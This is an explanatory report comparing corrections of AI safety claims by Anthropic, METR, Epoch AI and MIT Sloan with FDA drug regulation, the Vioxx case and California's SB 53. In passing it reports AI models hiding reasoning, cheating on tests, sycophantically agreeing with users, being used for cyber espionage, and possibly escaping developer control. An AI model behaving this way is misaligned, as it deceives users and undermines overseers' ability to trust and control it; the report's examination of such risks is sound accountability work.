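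Some entries add information without correcting anything. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 card saying it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers worry that such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Until then, readers of that section could not tell whether Anthropic had kept to this practice.

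The changelogs rarely record how Anthropic learned of a mistake, such as whether the people who wrote the card spotted it or a customer or rival complained. If Anthropic credited whoever found each mistake, as the journals' guidelines now allow, readers could see whether outsiders' reports lead to corrections.

### The speed of an attack

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It had high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. In its public summary, it wrote that, at the peak of the attack, the AI had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day, it corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". If "multiple" means ten or fewer, the original figure was at least 200 times too high.

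The notice at the foot of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the date, the old wording and the new wording. It is better than many of the changelog entries, but it follows a note about an extra hyperlink and does not explain what caused the mistake. Someone probably introduced the mistake when summarising the full report, in which Anthropic described thousands of requests at a rate of "multiple operations per second".

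The speed was part of Anthropic's evidence for its main claim, that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work by itself. In the full report, the company argued that the pace proved the hackers were not just asking the AI for help one step at a time. The correction did not undermine that argument, because the corrected speed of several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported broader scepticism about the claims, which a one-line correction of the speed could not resolve.

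The wrong figure also spread. The Cyber Express' *Chinese Hackers Weaponize Claude AI to Execute First Autonomous Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that the AI had "executed thousands of requests per second", and the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures and misuse, holds a copy of the article that includes that sentence.

### METR's time-horizon mistake

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR gives a model about 230 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a skilled person, and records which ones the model completes. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. People often cite this figure as evidence of how quickly AI is becoming able to work on its own.

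METR fits a curve to each model's results with this formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. The 80% time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed four times out of five, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours if β were 1, but 45 minutes if β were 0.5.

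METR's software was meant to choose the values of *h* and β that best fitted the results, but until 3 March 2026 it also penalised large values of β, a technique known as regularisation. This made every curve slightly too shallow. Strong models complete most of the short tasks, so their curves stay high for those tasks, and a shallower curve then reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore made the horizons of strong models too long. It usually made the horizons of weak models, which fail most of the longer tasks, too short.

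Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The mistake had lengthened the horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones, which made progress between them look faster than it was. METR released *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a larger set of tasks, in January, before the fix. It had published its original time-horizon data in March 2025, so if the penalty was there from the start, the mistake lasted about a year. METR did not say who found the mistake.

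METR published a long explanation on 20 March. Its author reasoned that one clear mistake would make readers suspect others, and so tested how much the results depended on other choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected 50% horizon of just under 12 hours, which fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when the author left out the publicly available tasks. When METR asked about this, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of those tasks. Using other reasonable curves reduced recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the estimated task lengths might account for about another 30%, although the author could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

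The mistake was therefore smaller than several uncertainties that remain. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and most of the alternative results fall inside them. The correction still matters, because the penalty biased strong models' results in one direction, while a confidence interval allows for error in either direction. METR's explanation is a good model for other evaluators because it gives the cause, size and direction of the error, and shows readers how much they should have trusted the original number.

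### Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a warning on the page for its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* benchmark that worked like a journal's expression of concern. Epoch AI said an AI-assisted review had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of these findings were right and promised new scores after people had checked them.

The repaired version followed on 12 June, 32 days later. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Errors were about as common in the main set (128 of 300) as among the 50 hardest problems (19 of 50), so the difficulty of checking some questions does not fully explain them.

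According to dates on systems-analysis.ru, a reference website, Epoch AI completed the main set in February 2025 and the hardest problems in June 2025. Faulty questions therefore appear to have remained in use for up to 15 months and about 11 months after those dates, respectively. Some must have been in use for longer, because the benchmark launched in November 2024. Mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but few other people could check the answers to such hard questions, and the secrecy that protected the test from cheating also made its errors harder to find.

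The errors mostly made AI models look weaker. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board after the errors were fixed, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore probably would not have changed someone's choice between two models, but they might have led someone to wrongly conclude that AI had not reached a given level of mathematical ability. Such an underestimate can delay safety precautions.

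Researchers have to run a model again to get a comparable score. They cannot simply adjust the old score, because the model might have given a right answer that the old key marked wrong, or a right answer to a question that has since changed. Epoch AI kept the old version of the benchmark available, so researchers can see which version an older claim used.

A developer can stop recommending a faulty benchmark instead of repairing it. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. A withdrawal can warn people away from a test quickly, but unlike a repair, it does not give them corrected scores to replace the ones they have already used.

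### The ransomware paper

The most serious academic case concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks. They had counted 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI.

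That calculation cannot support the claim, because a gang that once used AI to write a convincing email did not necessarily use AI to drive all its other attacks. The result also depended heavily on a few classifications. One gang, LockBit, accounted for 815 of the attacks, so if the researchers were wrong to class it as an AI user, the share would fall from 81% to 52%. The paper also described WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as AI-powered attacks.

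Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based tools for measuring cyber risk, and one of them was its co-founder. The title page listed their employer. Socket, another security company, pointed out in its post *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that the paper's advice to "embrace AI in cyber risk management" echoed Safe Security's marketing, which the paper cited. Socket added that the MIT research programme behind the paper is a consortium in which companies pay to collaborate. The method would be just as weak without these ties, but they were a good reason to have the number checked independently before MIT Sloan promoted it.

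Outsiders checked the findings at the end of October, more than six months after the paper's date. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the findings "almost complete nonsense" and said the paper gave no evidence that the gangs used AI. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), MIT Sloan then removed the paper and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* called this a retraction, but MIT Sloan did not use the note to tell readers to stop relying on the 80% figure, or even that anything was wrong.

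Michael Siegel, the lead author, told reporters that the main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. The paper's title, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, makes a much stronger claim. The authors should have published their evidence for each gang or, if they no longer stood by the 80% figure, withdrawn it in a proper notice.

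MIT had already shown that it could write a clearer notice. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT stated that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a student's paper on AI. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because the author had not requested this when told to. Privacy law and its own policy prevented MIT from disclosing the outcome of its internal review, but readers still knew not to use the findings. MIT doubted whether the student's data were reliable at all, whereas critics of the ransomware paper objected mainly to its method and lack of evidence. But a reader who has cited a wrong figure needs a clear warning in either case.

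### Silent edits and surviving errors

Outsiders can detect a silent edit only if somebody saved the earlier version, and even then the difference between the two versions can be hard to interpret. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, reported in *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) that it had detected changes to 251 sentences in the card on 14 July 2026. Most seem to be corrections to spacing, punctuation and page numbers, and Anthropic had added a changelog describing an update on 10 July. ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety findings and rated the edit low in severity.

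The count of 251 changed sentences therefore makes the changes sound much more alarming than they were, but a single altered figure would be easy to overlook in a list that long. ConductAtlas also published a digital fingerprint of each version, a code that changes if any character in the file does. A fingerprint can prove that a company has replaced a document, but someone still has to compare the two texts to see whether the change matters.

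None of the cases here shows a developer secretly changing a safety result, but that is only slightly reassuring, because a successful secret edit would go unnoticed. A changelog is also not enough, because a saved copy can be out of date. One copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a changelog that stops at 10 February, while a later copy has a further entry for 17 February about a changed score. Someone with only the first copy could not tell from its changelog that the score had changed.

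Other errors and inconsistencies remained after the first round of corrections. In its summary of the espionage campaign, Anthropic wrote that it had "high confidence" that the hackers were Chinese state-sponsored, but the opening of its full report presents this as fact. A copy of the report archived on 16 November, two days after the company corrected the speed, has the same unqualified wording. The ransomware paper contains a plainer mistake. Its text attributes 155 attacks to BlackCat and 189 to BlackBasta, while its table reverses the numbers. Neither problem affects the main conclusions, but checking each document in full after the first complaint would probably have caught both.

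### Changing a promise

Correcting a factual claim means admitting it was false when made, whereas changing a promise means the company is no longer bound by the original. Readers need to know which has happened, because a changed promise may remove an assurance even if the company never said anything untrue.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In September 2023, Anthropic defined the first three levels and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had reached ASL-3 without keeping its promise.

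Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The levels now referred to sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define the next level in advance. It later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had been more specific, because it also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show whether a model was approaching the threshold. The new policy did not include these.

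Anthropic has a good argument that it did not break the promise, since it had changed the policy about seven months before it released Opus 4. But it may not have told people clearly enough. Its main list of versions did not mention that the promise had been removed, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed the change. Obsolete added the information about the PDF to its article after publication, with a notice at the top. The PDF weakens the charge of secrecy, but "quietly" is still a fair description, because few readers will open a marked-up policy document to look for a missing promise. Obsolete's author also disclosed that he had received funding from the Omidyar Network, which had invested in Anthropic.

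The deeper disagreement was about what such a promise is worth. Anthropic objected to the suggestion that it could change the policy at any time. The chief executive and another senior officer must propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to hold the company accountable. This procedure makes a hasty change less likely, but everyone involved belongs to the company or to a body it set up. Customers and the public have no say, and the procedure does not guarantee that they will hear about a change.

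Anthropic could have published a short, clear notice that it was withdrawing its promise to define ASL-4 and its warning signs before reaching ASL-3, and explained why. It could also have stated whether any model it was then developing would have fallen under the old promise but not the new policy. That last detail matters most, because a company that relaxes a rule shortly before it applies may have done so to release a product.

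A later argument was about Anthropic's use of the word "clarification". Zvi pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review in the newsletter thezvi, that Anthropic had changed its description of the most dangerous biological and chemical threat from models that could significantly help attackers to models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. In version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic called this change a revision, but in the Opus 4.8 system card it called the change a clarification.

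Zvi was right that "revision" is a better word than "clarification", because the change moved some cases outside the threshold. For example, a model might save a team of skilled biologists a year of work but be unable to replace the one specialist they lack. That could count as significant help under the old description but not under the new one. Anthropic may have good reasons to focus on expertise if the lack of it is what stops most attackers.

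Anthropic also corrected a factual error about one of its own promises. In the first version of the Opus 4.6 card, it said it had promised to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it then changed "models" to "frontier models" to match the original promise. The new wording still differs from that promise, which appeared in the Opus 4.5 card and covered frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's abilities. The corrected sentence omits "clearly", so a frontier model only slightly better than Opus 4.5 would need a report under the new wording but perhaps not under the original promise. If Anthropic ever declines to write a report, its justification could depend on which wording it uses.

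### The corrections compared

The table includes only one of the changed promises, the one misquoted in the Opus 4.6 card, because the other changes did not correct an error. Delays are measured from publication unless stated otherwise.

| Case | What triggered it | Delay | Notice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5: training on test puzzles | Not stated | Same day | Changelog | New graph and description |
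| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: cheating test | Not stated | Over three months | Changelog and footnote | Results replaced |
| Mythos Preview: wrong quotation | Not stated | One day | Changelog | Quotation removed |
| Opus 4.8: token limit | Not stated | Six days | Changelog | Test description changed |
| Opus 4.6: misquoted promise | Not stated | Within a week | Changelog | Wording changed |
| Espionage report: speed | Not stated | One day | Note at foot of page | Figure changed, but error survives in press copies |
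| METR: time horizons | Not stated | Perhaps a year | Detailed explanation | Recent 50% horizons cut by up to 20% |
| Epoch AI: FrontierMath | AI-assisted review | About 11 to 15 months after completion | Warning, then changelog | 135 problems corrected and 12 removed |
| MIT Sloan: ransomware | Outside critics | Over six months | "Being updated" | Paper removed |

Nine cases are too few to estimate how often safety claims are wrong or how long corrections usually take. The short delays are particularly misleading, because errors that nobody has found yet don't appear in the table. All six developer cases come from Anthropic, whose changelogs make its mistakes easier to count. These cases don't show whether Anthropic makes more or fewer mistakes than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A developer that publishes little has less to correct. Obsolete noted that Google DeepMind took weeks to publish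 a safety report for its flagship model in 2025, and that the first version had few details.

The cases show that some good practices are feasible. Anthropic corrected a document within a day, Epoch AI warned readers a month before its correction was ready, and METR explained a technical mistake without hiding the uncertainty around it. The only correction that outsiders are known to have prompted also had the least informative notice. One case cannot establish a pattern, but organisations may describe their mistakes more frankly when they find them themselves.

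The most serious errors are harder to study. None of the developers' corrections appears to have changed whether a model passed a safety threshold, so they gave no obvious reason to reconsider a release. Developers can reverse a release, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it rolled back updates that had made GPT-4o agree with almost anything users told it. Either errors serious enough to require a reversal are rare in system cards, or developers and evaluators have not found or disclosed them. To find out which, researchers would need to save every system card on the day of its release, compare it with all later versions and have an independent team repeat a random sample of the tests.

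## How medicine enforces disclosure and correction

Drug companies have less freedom than AI developers to decide whether their own safety claims were wrong. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a company's data before a new drug goes on sale and can order a stronger warning afterwards. Companies must also report trial results, serious side effects, payments to doctors and researchers' financial interests. But many of these rules were weaker or missing when Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after more than five years on sale, because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

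### Stating the claim before the trial

Before a company gives a new drug to volunteers, it sends the FDA a plan for the trial. It must also register most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database, no later than 21 days after the first participant enrols. Small early trials, known as Phase 1, are exempt. The entry gives the main outcome, when the researchers will measure it and how many people they plan to recruit. Many leading journals set an earlier deadline and refuse to publish a trial registered after recruitment began.

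Registering a clinical trial makes it harder to change the main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a company registers heart attacks within a year as its main outcome, finds no benefit, then publishes a paper with chest pain at six months as the main outcome. The trial registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so readers can see the change.

The sponsor must post the results, even if they are unfavourable, within a year of completing the trial, as the FDA (2026) reminded companies in a press release. The posted results include deaths and serious side effects, which a journal article might leave out. A company still seeking approval for a drug can get an extension.

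### Investigators' financial interests

The federal regulation *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (eCFR, 1998) requires a company applying to sell a drug to report certain financial interests of the outside doctors who ran its main trials. The company must report pay that depends on the trial's outcome, patents or similar rights in the product, and more than $25,000 in other payments from the sponsor beyond the cost of the research. It must also report holdings of more than $50,000 in the sponsor's publicly traded shares, or a stake of any size if the shares have no public price. Interests held by a doctor's spouse or dependent children count too.

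The FDA can do much more with this information than an ordinary reader can. It considers whether the trial's design limited the risk of bias, for example by keeping doctors from knowing who was taking the drug or by having someone else measure the results. If it still has serious doubts, it can audit the doctor's data, ask for a new analysis, request another study or disregard the trial. The peer reviewers in the emergency medicine experiment had no comparable instructions for responding to a disclosure.

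The FDA first proposed a disclosure threshold of $5,000 for payments to investigators. In 1998 it settled on $25,000 and expected fewer than 10% of applications to need a disclosure, according to the Pink Sheet's *FDA Raises Financial Disclosure Threshold of Payments to Investigators to $25,000*. Enforcement was poor for years. In 2009, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined applications that the FDA had approved in 2007 and found that 42% lacked some of the required financial information. For 31% of the applications, the FDA had not documented a review of any financial information.

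Researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) face a lower threshold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2018), they must tell their university if their pay from a listed company and their shares in it together exceed $5,000, or if they hold any stake in an unlisted one. Grant reported in *NIH Finalizes Conflict Rules* that the threshold had previously been $10,000.

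Suppose a cardiologist earns $20,000 from a drug company in a year and owns $45,000 of its listed shares. If the company uses her trial to seek FDA approval, both interests fall below the agency's disclosure thresholds, so the company can certify that she has nothing to disclose. If she also has an NIH grant, she must tell her university about the full $65,000.

The university decides whether the interest could directly and significantly affect the research. If it could, the university must report it to the NIH with a plan to manage it, perhaps by appointing an independent monitor, changing the researcher's duties or having her sell the shares. The university must report the amount within a fairly narrow band, according to NIH's *Financial Conflict of Interest*, so it could not describe a $200,000 payment as "over $20,000". Anyone can ask for information about a senior researcher's conflict,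 and the university must reply within five business days unless it has already put the details online.

According to the NIH, a university that fails to identify or manage a conflict in time has 120 days to review what happened. Under the rules for federally funded research contracts in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a researcher whose unmanaged conflict affected a clinical study of a treatment must disclose it whenever she presents the results and request an addendum to earlier publications. Few disclosure rules require people to correct past omissions. The weakness of these rules is that the university judges a researcher whose grants it wants to keep, and its own investments are not covered.

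### Reporting side effects

During a trial, the company must tell the FDA and every doctor testing the drug about any side effect that is serious, unexpected and plausibly caused by the drug. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (IND stands for "investigational new drug") sets a limit of 15 calendar days, or seven if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. A side effect counts as unexpected if it is more severe than those the company has warned researchers about. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the company has warned only about raised liver enzymes.

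Deciding whether the drug was the cause is harder. A single case of a rare liver injury can be enough evidence, because drugs are a well-known cause of such injuries. Many older patients have heart attacks anyway, so a single heart attack is not enough. The company must compare the groups in the trial and report the problem if heart attacks are more common among people taking the drug, as they were with Vioxx.

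The seven-day period begins when the company first receives the information, but the 15-day period begins only when the company decides that it qualifies, which gives a slow or reluctant company some leeway. A company can report a reaction during a trial without admitting that the drug caused it, which removes one reason to stay silent. Once a drug is on sale, the company has 15 days from first receipt to report any serious and unexpected event, according to the eCFR.

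### Approval, promotion and recalls

FDA reviewers receive individual patients' records as well as the company's summary. They can repeat the company's calculations, rerun an analysis without a hospital whose data look suspicious, or look for side effects the company did not discuss. If they are not satisfied, the FDA sends the company a rejection letter with its reasons. The public usually had to rely on companies' descriptions of these letters until July 2025, when the FDA began publishing them. In BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, the analyst Ritu Baral said that companies can no longer easily misrepresent the letters.

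The FDA also polices what companies claim, and they cannot promote a drug as safe or effective before the agency has approved it. In August 2026, it sent Alar Pharmaceuticals an "untitled letter", which is milder than a warning letter, about misleading statements on the safety and effectiveness of an experimental ketamine drug for depression. The statements had appeared in a brochure and at the company's booth at a psychiatry conference in May (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*).

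If new dangers emerge after a drug is approved, the FDA can order a change to the label. For the most serious risks, it can require a warning in a black box at the top. It can also withdraw approval or ask a court to seize the product. The FDA generally cannot order a recall of an ordinary medicine, so drug recalls are usually voluntary. Companies normally cooperate because refusing would risk a public warning, a court case and lawsuits from patients.

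### Public records of payments to doctors

Makers of drugs and medical devices must also report what they give to doctors, some other clinicians and teaching hospitals. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal health agency, publishes these payments in a database called Open Payments. For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* sets the reporting threshold at $13.82 for a single payment or $138.13 over the year. A company must therefore report a $15 lunch it buys a doctor, although it could pay her $20,000 in consulting fees without having to disclose them in an FDA application.

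Companies reported $14.67 billion for 2025, up from $13.18 billion for 2024. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* breaks the 2025 total down into $9.50 billion for research, $1.25 billion in shares and other ownership interests, and $3.92 billion in general payments, such as consulting fees, speaking fees and meals. CMS publishes each year's data by the end of the following June, so the public may not learn about a payment made in January for almost 18 months.

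Companies report the payments in the database, so anyone can check doctors' own disclosures against it. In 2018, ProPublica and The New York Times found millions of dollars in company payments to José Baselga, the chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and reported that he had failed to disclose industry ties in dozens of journal articles. He resigned within days.

How much the payments affect patients is less clear. Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* (2026) cites research suggesting that doctors who receive general payments from a company are more likely to prescribe its drugs. The American Medical Association replies that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence. The link alone does not show whether payments influence prescribing, because companies may choose to pay doctors who already like their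 products.

### Why companies comply

The FDA's power to block sales gives companies the strongest reason to cooperate. A company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug, and it cannot recover the money until the FDA accepts its evidence. The FDA can refuse to begin a review if the required financial disclosures are missing.

FDA staff can use patient records to check the company's account. But with enough data, a company or a reviewer can usually find some measure on which the drug looks good. The plan filed before the trial reduces this problem by setting the question and the method of analysis. If the drug fails on its main outcome, the company cannot easily make up for it with a better result on another measure.

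These checks are much stronger before approval than after. Once a drug is on sale, the company is earning money from it, and the FDA has to justify disrupting a treatment that patients already use.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Merck had started the VIGOR trial four months earlier to show that the drug was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to one drug or the other. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but more heart attacks. In the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, Claire Bombardier and colleagues reported heart attack rates of 0.4% for Vioxx and 0.1% for naproxen, corresponding to 17 cases and four.

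The paper attributed the difference to naproxen, which might protect the heart as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protective, Vioxx was harmful, or both.

The paper also left out three heart attacks, all in people taking Vioxx. Including them would have brought the Vioxx total to 20, five times as many as in the naproxen group. The paper contained a reassuring claim that the extra heart attacks were confined to people who already had a medical reason to take aspirin. In their December 2005 expression of concern, the journal's editors wrote that leaving out the three cases had made this conclusion misleading.

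The authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The editors rejected this defence because the cut-off for stomach problems was a month later. Counting a drug's benefits for longer than its harms makes the drug look better, even if the researchers chose both dates in advance.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2000 | A Merck memo mentions the three extra heart attacks |
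| October 2000 | Merck reports them to the FDA |
| November 2000 | The journal publishes the paper without them |
| February 2001 | The FDA makes the full figures public |
| September 2001 | The FDA sends Merck a warning letter about its promotion of Vioxx |
| April 2002 | Merck adds information about heart risks to the label |
| September 2004 | Merck withdraws Vioxx |
| December 2005 | The journal publishes its expression of concern |

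The duty to give data to the regulator worked. The FDA knew about all 20 heart attacks a month before the paper appeared, and anyone could find them on its website three months after publication. The FDA also challenged Merck's promotion of the drug, including a press release that described its "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". It called that claim "simply incomprehensible" given the VIGOR results.

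The journal's correction system failed its readers, who had the wrong figures for five years although the right ones were public for most of that time. The editors said they had believed that the authors learned of the extra heart attacks too late to include them. They changed their minds after lawyers suing Merck obtained the memo, which showed that at least two authors had known more than four months before publication. The journal also had a financial interest in the article. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2006 that the medical journal had sold more than 900,000 reprints, mostly to Merck, for about $700,000.

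The FDA's power over labels was also too weak. It had to negotiate the new wording with Merck, and the label changed 14 months after the FDA published the figures. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order safety changes to labels and to require further studies of drugs already on sale. The same law made companies post trial results.

A later Merck trial resolved the question VIGOR had left open. It compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the Vioxx group and 26 in the placebo group. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it, and Merck soon took Vioxx off the market worldwide. Merck has maintained that it acted responsibly and that earlier placebo trials had not shown the danger. That may be true of those trials, but after VIGOR, Merck had a strong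 reason to run a placebo trial designed to measure heart risks, and it did not complete one.

In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, without admitting fault, to settle most of the lawsuits from patients and their families. The memo was those lawsuits' most useful contribution to the scientific record. In 2011, Merck agreed to pay $950 million to end government investigations and to plead guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Together, the two settlements equaled a little more than two years of the drug's sales at the 2003 level of about $2.5 billion a year. They may deter other companies, but they came too late to protect anyone who took Vioxx.

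### Criticisms of drug regulation

Companies still design, pay for and run most trials of their own drugs. The FDA can reanalyse the data, but it cannot recover a comparison that the company never made, such as a comparison with placebo in VIGOR. It also inspects few trial sites. In 2007, the same inspector general estimated that it had inspected about 1% of them between 2000 and 2005.

Defenders of the system reply that inspectors can concentrate on the sites that matter most to an application, and that taxpayers would otherwise have to fund the trials. A 2018 study by Moore and colleagues estimated the median cost of a trial used to support approval at $19 million. Governments are therefore unlikely to fund every trial, but they could afford to repeat a few important ones. Repeating them would also help with the bias that the Cochrane reviewers could not detect through ordinary quality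 checks.

Another criticism is that drug companies fund much of their regulator's work, with industry fees covering about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. In the 2025 fiscal year, a company paid about $4.3 million to have the FDA review a new drug application with clinical data. The FDA can reasonably reply that a company generally owes the fee whether or not it wins approval and cannot take its application to a more lenient American regulator. The FDA therefore has less reason to please a company than an auditor has to please a client it could lose. The fees also paid for more staff, which shortened reviews that had often taken more than two years.

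But the fees come with deadlines, which the FDA negotiates with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers made corrections but kept their main conclusion. If they are right, what the industry can ask for in return for the fees is more dangerous than the fees themselves.

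Enforcement is weakest for unreported trial results. On 30 March 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results or had not completed a quality check. It estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the rules had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The FDA did not disclose which years this figure covered, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Some probably are, but nobody can know how many of the missing results are unfavourable until the sponsors post them. Some of the trials also had public funding.

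The possible penalties listed in McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* are a public notice, the loss of federal grants and a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. If the sponsor does not fix the problem within 30 days of a formal notice, the law allows a further fine of up to $10,000 a day. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could therefore owe more than $3 million.

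The FDA rarely goes beyond preliminary notices. From 2013 to April 2026, it sent 232 of them and eight formal notices, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. As of July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed no fines. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned the FDA to impose fines. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that the FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish the preliminary notices.

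The FDA prefers to seek voluntary compliance, and it may close cases that are not worth pursuing, such as when the company no longer exists. Closing those cases is reasonable, but it does not explain why no active company has paid a fine. In October 2026, the FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). If either company still fails to report its results, the FDA will have another opportunity to impose its first fine.

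## What the law asks of AI developers and how their incentives differ

An AI developer in the United States can release a new model without a regulator's approval, whereas a drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug. The laws written for AI mostly require large developers to publish safety documents and forbid false statements about the most serious risks. Older laws on deceptive business practices and the sale of shares cover some of the same claims, often with much larger penalties. Courts have barely begun to apply either kind of law to AI safety claims.

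### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, contains the most specific American rules. It took effect in January 2026 and covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties.

A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own safety framework. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, and do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's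 control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside this ban.

The ban also does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless statement can still break the law. Suppose SB 53 applied to Corvane, the invented developer that reported a 98% refusal rate because its grading program counted every apology as a refusal. Corvane believed the figure when it published it, so a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have checked some of the answers by hand. Once Corvane's staff had found nine harmful answers among 100 supposed refusals, the company could no longer repeat the figure in good faith. It is less clear whether leaving the old system card online would count as repeating the statement.

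SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not expressly require developers to correct a system card.

SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new model to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can put this summary in its system card. The law does not require it to use outside evaluators, or to report what it paid them or whether they own its shares. If the developer redacts a required document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. This rule covers documents that developers publish to comply with the law, so it would not have governed Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report.

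The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. It applies only to large developers, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California Assembly analysis records that late amendments added the good-faith exception and lowered a maximum penalty from $10 million. According to another California Assembly analysis, one draft would have required annual outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement.

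SB 53's whistleblower protections may discourage false claims more than its fine does, because the people who ran a test are often the only ones who know that the published result is wrong. A developer may not punish employees who work on the most serious safety risks for telling the attorney general that the company has broken the law, or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

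### Other American rules and proposals

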